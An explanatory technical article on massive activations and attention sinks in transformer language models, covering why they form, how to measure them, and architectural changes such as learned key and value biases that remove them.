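# Architectural changes that remove massive activations and attention sinks in transformers

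## What massive activations and attention sinks are, and why transformers form them

Most transformer language models develop massive activations and attention sinks during training, although nobody designs them to. A massive activation is a single number in the model's internal state that is at least about a thousand times larger than a typical one. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of which word it is. Massive activations and attention sinks tend to occur on the same tokens.

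Engineers often run large models with 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 distinct values. If those values have to span −2,600 to 2,600 to accommodate massive activations, they lie about 20 apart, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. Attention sinks make attention patterns harder to interpret and complicate the processing of very long texts. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several architectural changes that prevent massive activations, attention sinks or both from forming.

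### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Much of this research studies LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. Each hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers, or dimensions, and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

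No block replaces the hidden state. Each one adds its output to what was already there, and this running sum is the residual stream. In the usual layout, pre-norm, a block normalizes its input but adds its output as it stands:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is a token's hidden state before block $i$, and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by its root-mean-square size:

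$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert h \rVert$ the length of the vector. (Real models also multiply each dimension by a learned scale, which one can fold into the next weight matrix.) Nothing in this layout limits how large a value in the residual stream may grow. And since RMSNorm divides every dimension by the same number, one huge value shrinks all the others.

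An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. From each token's normalized hidden state a head computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that come from three learned matrices. The score $s_{ij}$ between the current token $i$ and another token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, up to a constant factor. The softmax then turns scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

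$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The weights are always positive and sum to 1. The sums stop at $i$ because a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Massive activations act as constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named the large values massive activations and loosely defined them as values whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 values in a short sentence's hidden states were massive. They appeared in two of the 4,096 dimensions (1415 and 2533) and on two tokens (the first token and the first full stop or line break). Other models showed the same pattern, though the specific dimensions and tokens varied.

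| Model | Largest value | Median | Dimensions | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations arise suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

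Massive activations differ from residual sinks, which are fixed dimensions that are large on nearly every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found a residual sink in the vision transformer MAE ViT-L, where dimension 927 was uniformly large across all tokens and no massive activations appeared. Someone inspecting a model therefore can't distinguish the two from a large maximum alone.

To test what massive activations do, the same researchers ran LLaMA2-7B up to the layer where the massive activations first appear, overwrote those few values, and continued the computation. Setting them to zero reduced the model's mean accuracy on five commonsense and question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would score, and raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) to infinity. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Setting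 the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%. LLaMA2-13B's accuracy similarly fell from 71.94% to 37.50% with zeros but was 71.92% with averages.

So the model depends on these values being there but not on any information in them. They work like the bias term $b$ in a linear function $y = Wx + b$. But the experiment used a trained model whose later layers had already adapted to those constants, so it doesn't show whether a model trained differently would need them.

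### Attention sinks and the no-op problem

From layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onward, just after the massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the two tokens that carry them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, count a token as a sink only if it receives high attention and carries little information, which excludes relevant words that a head attends to strongly. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks in models with as few as 14 million parameters. In a small model they trained, the sink emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps.

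The common explanation starts with attention heads that are useful only for specific inputs. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites two examples from earlier research. A head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in LLaMA2-7B shows varied attention on computer code but falls back to the first token on Wikipedia text. For most tokens, such a head has nothing useful to add to the residual stream, so its best output would be the zero vector, which leaves the stream unchanged (a no-op).

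Softmax makes it hard for a head to output nothing, because the attention weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, none of them relevant, with value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). If all three scores are 0, each token gets a weight of one third and the head adds (0.33, 1.00) to the stream, which is noise. Lowering all three scores to −10 gives the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Now add a fourth token at the front with a value vector of (0.01, 0.01) and a score of 5. Since $e^5$ is about 148, this token gets 148/151 of the attention, or 98%, and the others get 0.7% each. The output shrinks to about (0.016, 0.030), roughly a thirtieth of its former length, because almost all the weight is now on a vector close to zero.

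*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, derives from the triangle inequality that the length of a head's output cannot exceed the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors, so attention on short value vectors yields a short output.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) had found this arrangement in BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. More than 97% of the outlying values they recorded were at delimiters (full stops, commas and the special token that separates sentences). An attention head connected with the most affected dimension put nearly all its attention on these tokens, whose value vectors were small.

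Ran-Milo proved this intuition for one artificial task. Each sequence contains one trigger token, where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens, excluding the first. At every other position it must output zero. A one-layer softmax model that solves this task with vanishing error must put almost all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. The proof is by contradiction. If ordinary tokens received a noticeable share of attention at those positions, their value vectors would have to be nearly zero to keep the output at zero, and the model could not compute their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem is weaker and guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. The theorem shows that softmax attention can require a sink, but it doesn't show that ordinary language requires one, because the task gives the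 first token its own label and no content. The proof relies on the attention weights summing to a positive constant, and attention without that constraint can solve the same task with no sink.

Bondarenko and colleagues hypothesized why a no-op in attention requires enormous values elsewhere in the network. Pushing a softmax weight towards zero takes an ever larger gap between scores. Normalization sits between the residual stream and the scores and flattens its input, so the feed-forward block before it has to produce a very large value to preserve that gap. Because the weight never reaches exactly zero, training keeps pushing the value up. Later work has filled in the mechanism and corrected parts of the hypothesis.

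### From a feed-forward block to a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the sequence in LLaMA models and in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. They count each layer as two blocks, so LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks. The odd-numbered blocks are attention and the even-numbered ones are feed-forward.

The large values come from block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2. Such a block multiplies its input by two different matrices, passes one of the results through a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and projects the product back to 4,096 dimensions. For the tokens that matter here, the nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged. Each output is then a sum of products of two linear functions of the input, which makes it quadratic. In the dimensions that become massive, a single direction dominates:

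$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, $s$ is a unit vector, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large coefficient for dimension $k$. A normalized hidden state in this model has length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so a token that points exactly along $s$ receives $4096\,\lambda_k$, compared with about $\lambda_k$ on average for a token that points in a random direction. The affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they jump together and keep an almost fixed ratio to each other.

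This amplifier makes the growth sudden, but sinks and massive activations can form without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured a peak activation of 3,818 in the standard design. The peak was still 688 in a model with a single linear map in each feed-forward block, and 637 in a model with only attention blocks, where it built up over many layers. All three models had sinks.

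Once a massive activation enters the residual stream, it stays nearly constant through the middle blocks, because each block can only add to the stream and these blocks add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller in the same dimensions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes this plateau to the residual path alone and finds no new massive activations in the middle blocks.

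Each attention block then normalizes its input. Take a token with 2,622 in one dimension, 1,547 in another and 0.2 in each of the remaining 4,094. Its length is about 3,044, so RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/3,044. The two large values become 55 and 33, and each 0.2 becomes 0.004. In a token with 0.2 in every dimension, each entry would have become 1. Normalization therefore removes almost all of what the token encoded in its other dimensions, leaving a sparse vector with two large entries. The ratio between these entries is nearly the same across tokens with massive activations, so the normalized tokens are nearly identical. In LLaMA2-7B, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, approaches 1 after block 4.

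A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. Because only a few of the input's entries are nonzero, the key depends on only a few rows of the key matrix and lies in one or two dimensions of the head's key space, apart from the keys of ordinary tokens. A head forms a sink if its queries lie closer to this key than to the ordinary keys, because the token then gets a high score from almost every position. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention depends on the content of the text. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's hidden state has a far larger norm than the others, but its key and value have much smaller norms than average. Its high scores therefore come from the small angle between its key and the other tokens' queries.

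*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in LLaMA2-7B, the length of the first token's hidden state and the attention it receives both jump at around layer 2, which is consistent with a link between the two.

Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations, so the hidden state returns to an ordinary range before the model makes its prediction. In LLaMA2-7B, block 62 does this by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign in the affected dimensions. In Qwen3 8B, blocks 70 and 72 of 72 do it together.

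Researchers disagree somewhat about what a sink contributes to the attention output. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add almost the same vector to the output at every position, and they regard that vector as a bias the model uses. Gu and colleagues emphasize that the sink tokens' value vectors have small norms. They describe the sink as acting only as a bias on the keys, which stores surplus attention and adds nothing to the output. In both accounts, the contribution hardly depends on the input. Which account is right affects whether a substitute for the sink needs its own value vector.

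### Why the first token

Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore exactly 1 in every head, and for this token the attention block reduces to a linear map that is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map pushes whatever token comes first towards the trigger direction $s$. They tested every vocabulary entry of seven models in first position, and in each model more than 98% of the entries developed massive activations (31,887 of 32,000 in LLaMA2-7B). The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose representations had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way, because in the early layers several heads attend from such a token mostly to itself, which isolates it much as the mask isolates the first token.

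The first token is also the only one that every other token can attend to. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that this makes it a natural place to store a constant. Delimiters carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information.

Gu and colleagues found that attention sinks do not require meaningful text. When they fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens, the first token was still a sink in 91% of heads, compared with 99% for natural text. When they fed it one token repeated over and over, there was no sink. Every position then had the same hidden state and every token had massive activations, so no single key stood out and attention spread across the tokens. Training data also affects the sink's position. When they trained small models on sequences with random tokens in the first two positions, the sink moved to the second token.

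### How firmly the steps depend on each other

Researchers disagree about which step in this chain causes sinks in standard models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks follow from the collapse of the first token into a nearly constant vector, and that earlier work overstated the role of the softmax. This explanation fits the order of events inside a trained model but, unlike the no-op account, does not explain why training would favour such a collapse. The collapse also cannot be the only way sinks form, since they persist in models whose normalization prevents massive activations.

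Changes to training can also move massive activations and attention sinks in opposite directions. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the peak activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 while the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. This suggests that larger activations don't necessarily produce stronger sinks. Saturation in normalization would explain this, because once two entries dominate the vector, making them larger barely changes the normalized result. In another run, they computed the training loss only on positions after the first 1,024, and sinks fell to 13.0% of heads while the peak activation rose to 38,470. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words when distant ones aren't useful, and that training on short stretches of text encourages this.

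Other explanations concern gradients and the optimizer. Under a causal mask, a token that many later positions attend to receives gradients from all of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reviews work on this "gradient sink", including a modification that weakens the gradient along the value path and suppresses massive activations but leaves attention sinks in place. The same review cites evidence that Adam, the usual training algorithm, causes large values to line up with single dimensions because it rescales each dimension separately. These accounts are compatible with the no-op explanation, since they address why the values grow so large and where, more than why a head needs a sink.

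### Two places to intervene

Changing the attention operation can give a head another way to add nothing. Options include an extra key that belongs to no token, attention weights that can reach zero or sum to less than 1, and a gate that scales down the head's output. The head then no longer has to put its surplus attention on a real token, and the massive activations that made that token recognizable may also become unnecessary.

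Architectural changes can also target the path of the large values. A second normalization at the end of each block limits what the block can add to the residual stream. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that acts on each dimension separately stops a huge value from shrinking the rest of the vector. Both changes act directly on the massive activations but don't solve the no-op problem, and heads can still learn to pick out the first token by other means.

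## How to measure whether a model has lost them

An architectural change can remove massive activations but leave attention sinks in place, so a check needs at least one statistic for attention and one for hidden states. Researchers use several of each, and different statistics sometimes share a name. Whether a model passes can depend on which ones are used.

### Statistics for attention sinks

For each head, Gu and colleagues average the attention that a token receives over all the positions that can attend to it. In layer $l$ and head $h$, for a text of $T$ tokens, token $k$ receives

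$$a_k^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}^{(l,h)}$$

where $\alpha_{ik}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $k$. First-token attention is the average of $a_1$ over all heads and layers.

Average first-token attention doesn't show how attention differs between layers and heads. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 0.467 in a standard model, but 0.83 in layer 21. The average fell to 0.048 when they added an output gate, which multiplies each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1.

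First-token attention also depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. These weights average 0.074 over 64 tokens and 0.0022 over 4,096. A reading of 0.048 would therefore be below the average for an even head on a 64-token text, but about 22 times that average on a 4,096-token text.

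The sink ratio counts heads instead of averaging them:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[a_1^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ at 0.3 and fix $T$ at 64, because the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. They concede there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

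Two models can have the same first-token attention but different sink ratios. If every head gives the first token 25% of its attention, first-token attention is 25% and the sink ratio is zero. If a quarter of the heads give it 97% and the rest give it 1%, first-token attention is still 25%, but the sink ratio is also 25%. The sink ratio's threshold is also too low for very short prompts. In an eight-token prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens gives the first token 34% on average, so it counts as a sink head.

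Both statistics leave out sinks at other positions, such as the full stops and line breaks that attract attention in LLaMA2-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore use a broader sink ratio, with the same threshold and text length. They count a head if any position in the first half of the text receives average attention above 0.3, which includes sinks on the second token or an early full stop. But they divide by $T$ for every position, which makes the threshold harder to reach at later positions. Only 33 of 64 tokens can attend to token 32, so its average cannot exceed 0.52 even if all 33 give it their full attention. Because of these differences, sink ratios from the two papers are not directly comparable.

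### Statistics for massive activations

Let $M_l$ be the largest absolute value in the hidden states after layer $l$, over all tokens $t$ and dimensions $j$. Some papers report the maximum of $M_l$ over layers as the peak activation, and others report its mean:

$$M_l = \max_{t,j}\left|h^{(l)}_{t,j}\right|, \qquad P_{\max} = \max_l M_l, \qquad P_{\mathrm{mean}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} M_l$$

$P_{\max}$ can come from a single layer. $P_{\mathrm{mean}}$ also depends on how many layers contain the large values, so large values in only a few layers barely affect it in a deep model. Neither metric can be used to distinguish a massive activation from a residual sink, because both discard the token and dimension where the maximum occurred.

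In symbols, the definition of a massive activation by Sun, Chen and colleagues is

$$\left|h^{(l)}_{t,j}\right| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \left|h^{(l)}_{t,j}\right| \gtrsim 1000 \cdot \operatorname{median}\left|h^{(l)}\right|$$

The second condition leaves borderline cases. "Massive Activations in Large Language Models" lists 156.9 as the fifth-largest value for LLaMA2-7B, about 785 times the median, but doesn't count it as massive. The test also needs to count how many tokens have the large value, because a residual sink of 1,500 on every token would meet both conditions.

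These definitions can give different verdicts on the same hidden states. Take a model with three layers:

| Layer | Largest value | Median | Ratio | Massive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 250 | no |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.5 | 3,000 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 0.5 | 80 | no |

$P_{\max}$ is 1,500 and $P_{\mathrm{mean}}$ is 530, so a threshold of 1,000 would detect massive activations with $P_{\max}$ but miss them with $P_{\mathrm{mean}}$. The last layer alone has no value larger than 40. If the median in layer 2 were 3 instead of 0.5, the value of 1,500 would be only 500 times the median and would no longer qualify as massive.

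When only one layer has a massive activation, the gap between $P_{\mathrm{mean}}$ and the largest layer maximum grows with the number of layers. In a 30-layer model where the maximum activation is 1,500 in one layer and 40 in each of the other 29, $P_{\mathrm{mean}}$ is 89, which is below even the cut-off of 100. The gap is small in an ordinary pretrained model because massive activations persist through most layers. If LLaMA2-7B had a maximum of 2,600 in 29 of its 32 layers and maxima near zero in the other three, $P_{\mathrm{mean}}$ would be about 2,360.

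### Why the same kind of gate seems to work so differently

Three papers report peak activation with and without an output gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues found that the gate lowered the peak from 1,053 to 94, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a drop from 3,818 to 202. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a proportionally smaller drop, from 6,000 to 2,800.

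| | Qiu, Wang and colleagues | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Qiu, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 1,053 | 3,818 | 6,000 |
| With gate | 94 | 202 | 2,800 |
| Reduction | 11-fold | 19-fold | 2-fold |
| Statistic | mean of layer maxima | "maximal activation magnitudes" | maximum in the network, two significant digits |
| Parameters | 15 billion, 2.54 billion active per token | 7 billion | 2 billion |
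| Training tokens | 400 billion | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Highest learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |

Part of the difference comes from averaging over layers. In the standard model of Qiu, Wang and colleagues, massive activations appear in the sixth layer and persist in later layers, so the mean is fairly close to the maximum. In their gated model, the largest values grow gradually with depth, so the mean can be far below the maximum. If, for illustration, the large values filled 25 of 30 layers in the standard model and the gated model's maxima rose linearly from near zero, the means of 1,053 and 94 would correspond to maxima of about 1,260 and 190. The reduction would then be nearly sevenfold instead of elevenfold.

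Averaging cannot explain a remaining value of 2,800. Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute what remains in their gated models mainly to residual sinks. An output gate reduces the pressure to form massive activations, but residual sinks arise from normalization. Adding one change aimed at normalization lowered the peak further, to 640, and adding a different one lowered it to 430. The attention gate was the same in all three models, which supports the residual-sink explanation. Residual sinks would also count towards the other two papers' statistics, so they explain the gap only if they were smaller in those papers' models, and neither paper reports them separately.

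Differences in training setup could also explain much of the gap. Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained peaks from 1,447 to 12,275 in standard 7-billion-parameter models by changing only optimizer settings. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion cut the peak from 3,818 to 1,848, about the same proportional cut that Qiu, Huang and colleagues got from the gate, but the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. The published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

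The two lower readings are also not enough to tell whether massive activations are gone. With a mean of 94, individual layers could still be above 100. A maximum of 202 is above 100, but it counts as massive only if the median is about 0.2 or lower.

### Sinks that move instead of disappearing

Some changes give a head a learned place to put surplus attention, such as a key and value that belong to no token, a sink logit (an extra term in the softmax denominator), or a trainable token in front of the text. First-token attention can then be near zero even though the head still discards most of its attention.

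Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a learned key, 2% to the first word and 3% to all other words together. A program that records only the weights between words reports a first-token attention of 0.02 and no sink. In fact the sink has moved to the learned key. To detect this, one can compute the average attention to the learned slot as if it were another token, and apply the same threshold of 0.3. For a sink logit $b$, the slot's share at position $i$ is

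$$\alpha_{i,\mathrm{slot}} = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}} = 1 - \sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}$$

so it equals whatever is missing from the weights on actual tokens. Dividing those weights by their sum shows how the head ranks the words among themselves. In the example, the first word gets 0.02/0.05, or 40%, so the head still favours it, although it now adds little to the output.

Trainable sink tokens require more care because they occupy a position in the sequence. First-token attention stays high if the program counts the trainable token as position 1, but it may fall to near zero in the same model if counting starts at the first word. The trainable token also has a hidden state in every layer, which can contain massive activations. A learned key or a sink logit has no hidden state, so peak activation never includes its size.

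An output gate can remove the sink without creating a new one, because the head can shrink its output by multiplication and doesn't need a token to absorb surplus attention. A drop in first-token attention wouldn't be enough to show this, since the sink could have moved to a full stop. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured a broader sink ratio, which fell from 46.0% to 4.5% with their gate. This makes it less likely that the sink moved to another position in the first half of the text.

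Measuring peak activation only in the residual stream can also miss large values that have moved elsewhere. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested one normalization change that multiplies each dimension by a learned factor before RMSNorm. The peak in the residual stream fell from 2,800 to 640, but large values reappeared inside the normalization step, where the factor for one dimension reached 7.19 in one of their models.

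Whether moving a sink is enough depends on the purpose. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models with learned sinks, the actual tokens have neither sinks nor massive activations, although residual sinks remain. That may be enough for an engineer who only needs the model to work in low-precision arithmetic. Someone who wants to know whether heads have stopped discarding attention needs to measure the share that goes to the learned slot.

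### A checking procedure

The following steps combine the choices of these papers and avoid the main ways of getting a false result.

1. **Use ordinary text at two lengths.** About 100 passages of 64 tokens allow comparison with published sink ratios. Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 passages of 4,096 tokens to locate massive activations. The passages should contain full stops and line breaks, since these can carry massive activations too. Do not test on one repeated token, because the sink can vanish on such input even in a standard model. Subject matter is less important: Gu and colleagues found that the sink ratio hardly varied across the 17 domains of a standard training corpus.

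2. **Run each passage with and without a beginning-of-sequence token**, the marker that many models expect before a text. With the marker, first-token attention measures attention to the marker, so record attention to the first word separately. Gu and colleagues leave the marker out. A model that has a sink in only one of the two conditions hasn't lost it.

3. **Record every layer.** Massive activations usually appear early and vanish before the output, so the last layer can look normal in a model that has them. A single middle layer isn't enough either, since values can build up gradually with depth. Report $M_l$ and the median for each layer, along with both $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\mathrm{mean}}$.

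4. **Count all positions, including learned ones.** For each value that passes the test for massive activations, note its token and dimension, to separate massive activations from residual sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues apply an older numerical rule for dimensions that are large on many tokens: values above 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 passages. In LLaMA2-7B this rule found 10 dimensions, none of which held massive activations. The two can overlap in other models, so the dimension number alone doesn't decide the matter. For attention, report $a_k$ for every position and for any learned slot.

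5. **Compare with a standard model trained in the same way, at the same point in training.** In the standard design of Qiu, Huang and colleagues, the peak exceeded 40,000 during training and ended at 6,000, so an early checkpoint of one model and a final checkpoint of another are not comparable. Check the prediction loss as well. Gu and colleagues pushed the sink ratio of a small model down to 0.01% by raising weight decay from 0.1 to 5.0, but the loss rose from 3.73 to 5.24.

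6. **Train several seeds of both designs.** A seed fixes the random starting weights and usually the order of the data. The three papers on gating give one value per configuration, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. Testing one trained model on more text can't reveal it: across 100 passages, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of only about 5.5% of its mean. Three seeds per design would give a first idea of the range, and a twofold drop in peak activation needs that check more than a nineteenfold one.

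## Adding learned key and value biases to attention

A head with surplus attention needs somewhere to put it, and that place doesn't have to be a word. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, which every query can attend to and which belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

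The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all tokens in the text, and $d$ is the number of dimensions per head. Adding $k'$ gives the score matrix an extra column, and adding $v'$ gives the value matrix an extra row. Training adjusts $k'$ and $v'$ like any other weights, and after training they are the same for every text.

For a single token $i$, the formula becomes easier to read if $\beta_i$ stands for the share of attention that goes to $k'$, and $\bar o_i$ for what the head would have output without the bias:

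$$o_i = (1-\beta_i)\,\bar o_i + \beta_i v', \qquad \beta_i = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}}{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}+\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

In the earlier example, a head with no sink and three irrelevant tokens, all with a score of 0, adds (0.33, 1.00) of noise to the residual stream. Suppose that $k'$ scores 5 in place of the first token, and that $v'$ is zero. The bias then takes 148/151 of the attention, or 98%, and the output shrinks to (0.007, 0.020), about a fiftieth of its former length. The first token no longer has to serve as the sink.

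The head can still contribute when a token matches the query strongly. If the second token scores 10 against a later query while $k'$ still scores 5, the bias gets only 0.7% of the attention and the head outputs about (0, 1.99), which is nearly that token's value vector of (0, 2).

### Parameters, code and cache

The biases add $2d$ parameters per head, where $d$ is the head dimension. GPT-2 with 12 layers and 768 dimensions would gain 18,432 parameters, about 0.015% of its 124 million. LLaMA2-7B would gain 262,144, about 0.004%.

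The causal mask needs an extra column so that every query can attend to $k'$. If $k'$ comes before the other keys, token $i$ can attend to the first $i+1$ columns instead of the first $i$.

LLaMA models encode position by rotating queries and keys, but $k'$ has no position. If the code rotates the query but not $k'$, $k'$ acts like a key at position zero, and its score changes with the query's position. Using the unrotated query for that score avoids this. The published formulas for the biases omit positional encoding. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because it adds position information to the hidden state before the first layer.

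During text generation, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Since $k'$ and $v'$ are weights, the program can write them into one extra cache slot per head at the start or attach them at each step. Code that deletes old cache entries must keep the extra slot, and position counts must exclude it.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 from scratch, each on about 2 billion tokens: the standard model, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with $k'$ and $v'$. After 50,000 steps, all three had a validation score of 3.04. This is probably the average loss, equivalent to a perplexity of about 21, although the paper calls it a perplexity. A perplexity of 3.04 would be implausibly good for such a small model.

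Only the biases removed the massive activations. The standard model and the model with a sink token both had them, while in the model with biases the largest activations rose gradually from layer to layer.

The attention sink moved to the new slot. In the model with biases, most of the attention went to $k'$, even in the earliest layers, when averaged over 50 sentences of 30 tokens. The biases therefore eliminate attention sinks only if the new slot isn't counted, though Su and colleagues write in their survey that the biases eliminate both sinks and massive activations.

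Sun, Chen and colleagues also tried three other ways of adding a bias, and massive activations formed with all of them:

- **A key and value fixed at zero.** The key's score is then always 0, so a head can favour it only by pushing every other score down.
- **An extra term in each score.** This is the product of two learned numbers, one for the query's position and one for the key's.
- **A learned value added after the softmax,** with no key.

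The failure of the extra score term is a little surprising, because the term lets a head favour the first position without relying on the hidden state. Perhaps the model still needs massive activations to shrink the first token's value vector, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Limited computing resources restricted the experiments to a small GPT-2. They did not establish whether the result holds in larger models or how the biases affect training stability.

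### Separating the key from the value

Gu and colleagues tested the key bias and the value bias separately in small LLaMA-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. Each model had 10 layers with 8 heads and trained for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. The sink ratios below use the threshold of 0.3 and 64-token texts.

| Design | Heads with a sink on the learned slot | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
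|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Key and value biases | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Key bias, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Value bias only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

Adding a key bias stopped the first token from acting as a sink, whether or not the accompanying value was learned. A value bias alone barely changed the sink. Massive activations also disappeared with either form of key bias, but not with the value bias alone. In the model with a sink token, they appeared on that token.

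About four times as many heads used the learned slot as had used the first token in the standard model, so the slot doesn't just take over an existing sink. More heads seem to discard attention when they can do so easily. The trained model also relies on the slot. When Gu and colleagues removed the biases after training, performance dropped significantly and the sink did not return to the first token.

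### Why the key matters

If $v'$ is zero, the head's output is $(1-\beta_i)\,\bar o_i$. The learned key determines how much the output shrinks, and the amount can vary by token because $\beta_i$ depends on the query. A value bias alone gives $\bar o_i + v'$, which applies the same correction to every token. In the example with three irrelevant tokens, a $v'$ of (−0.33, −1.00) would cancel the noise exactly, but other words would produce different noise. The head would also still subtract (0.33, 1.00) when it attends to a relevant word.

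An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, which compares five forms of attention, including versions with a fixed value bias, with the key and value biases of Sun, Chen and colleagues, and with a learned factor that multiplies the head's output directly. They conclude that massive activations and attention sinks together act as an implicit scaling factor that depends on the context. On this account, the model needs a way to reduce a head's output, and a key bias provides one.

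Fixing $v'$ at zero, as the key bias does, did not raise validation loss in these small models, so they did not need the slot to add a constant vector to the output. This favours the view of Gu and colleagues that the sink only stores surplus attention. A larger model might still use a learned value.

The value can do harm, however, if it is large and the model can't change it. Gu and colleagues fixed $v'$ at a vector with a single nonzero entry and varied its length:

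| Length of fixed $v'$ | Heads with a sink on the slot | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

At length 20, the heads were again putting most of their attention on the first token, and massive activations had returned. This follows from the formula, since a head that puts most of its attention on the slot now adds nearly all of $v'$ to its output, so attending to the slot is no longer close to a no-op. The validation loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72, so discarding attention on the first token instead of the slot did not visibly hurt the model.

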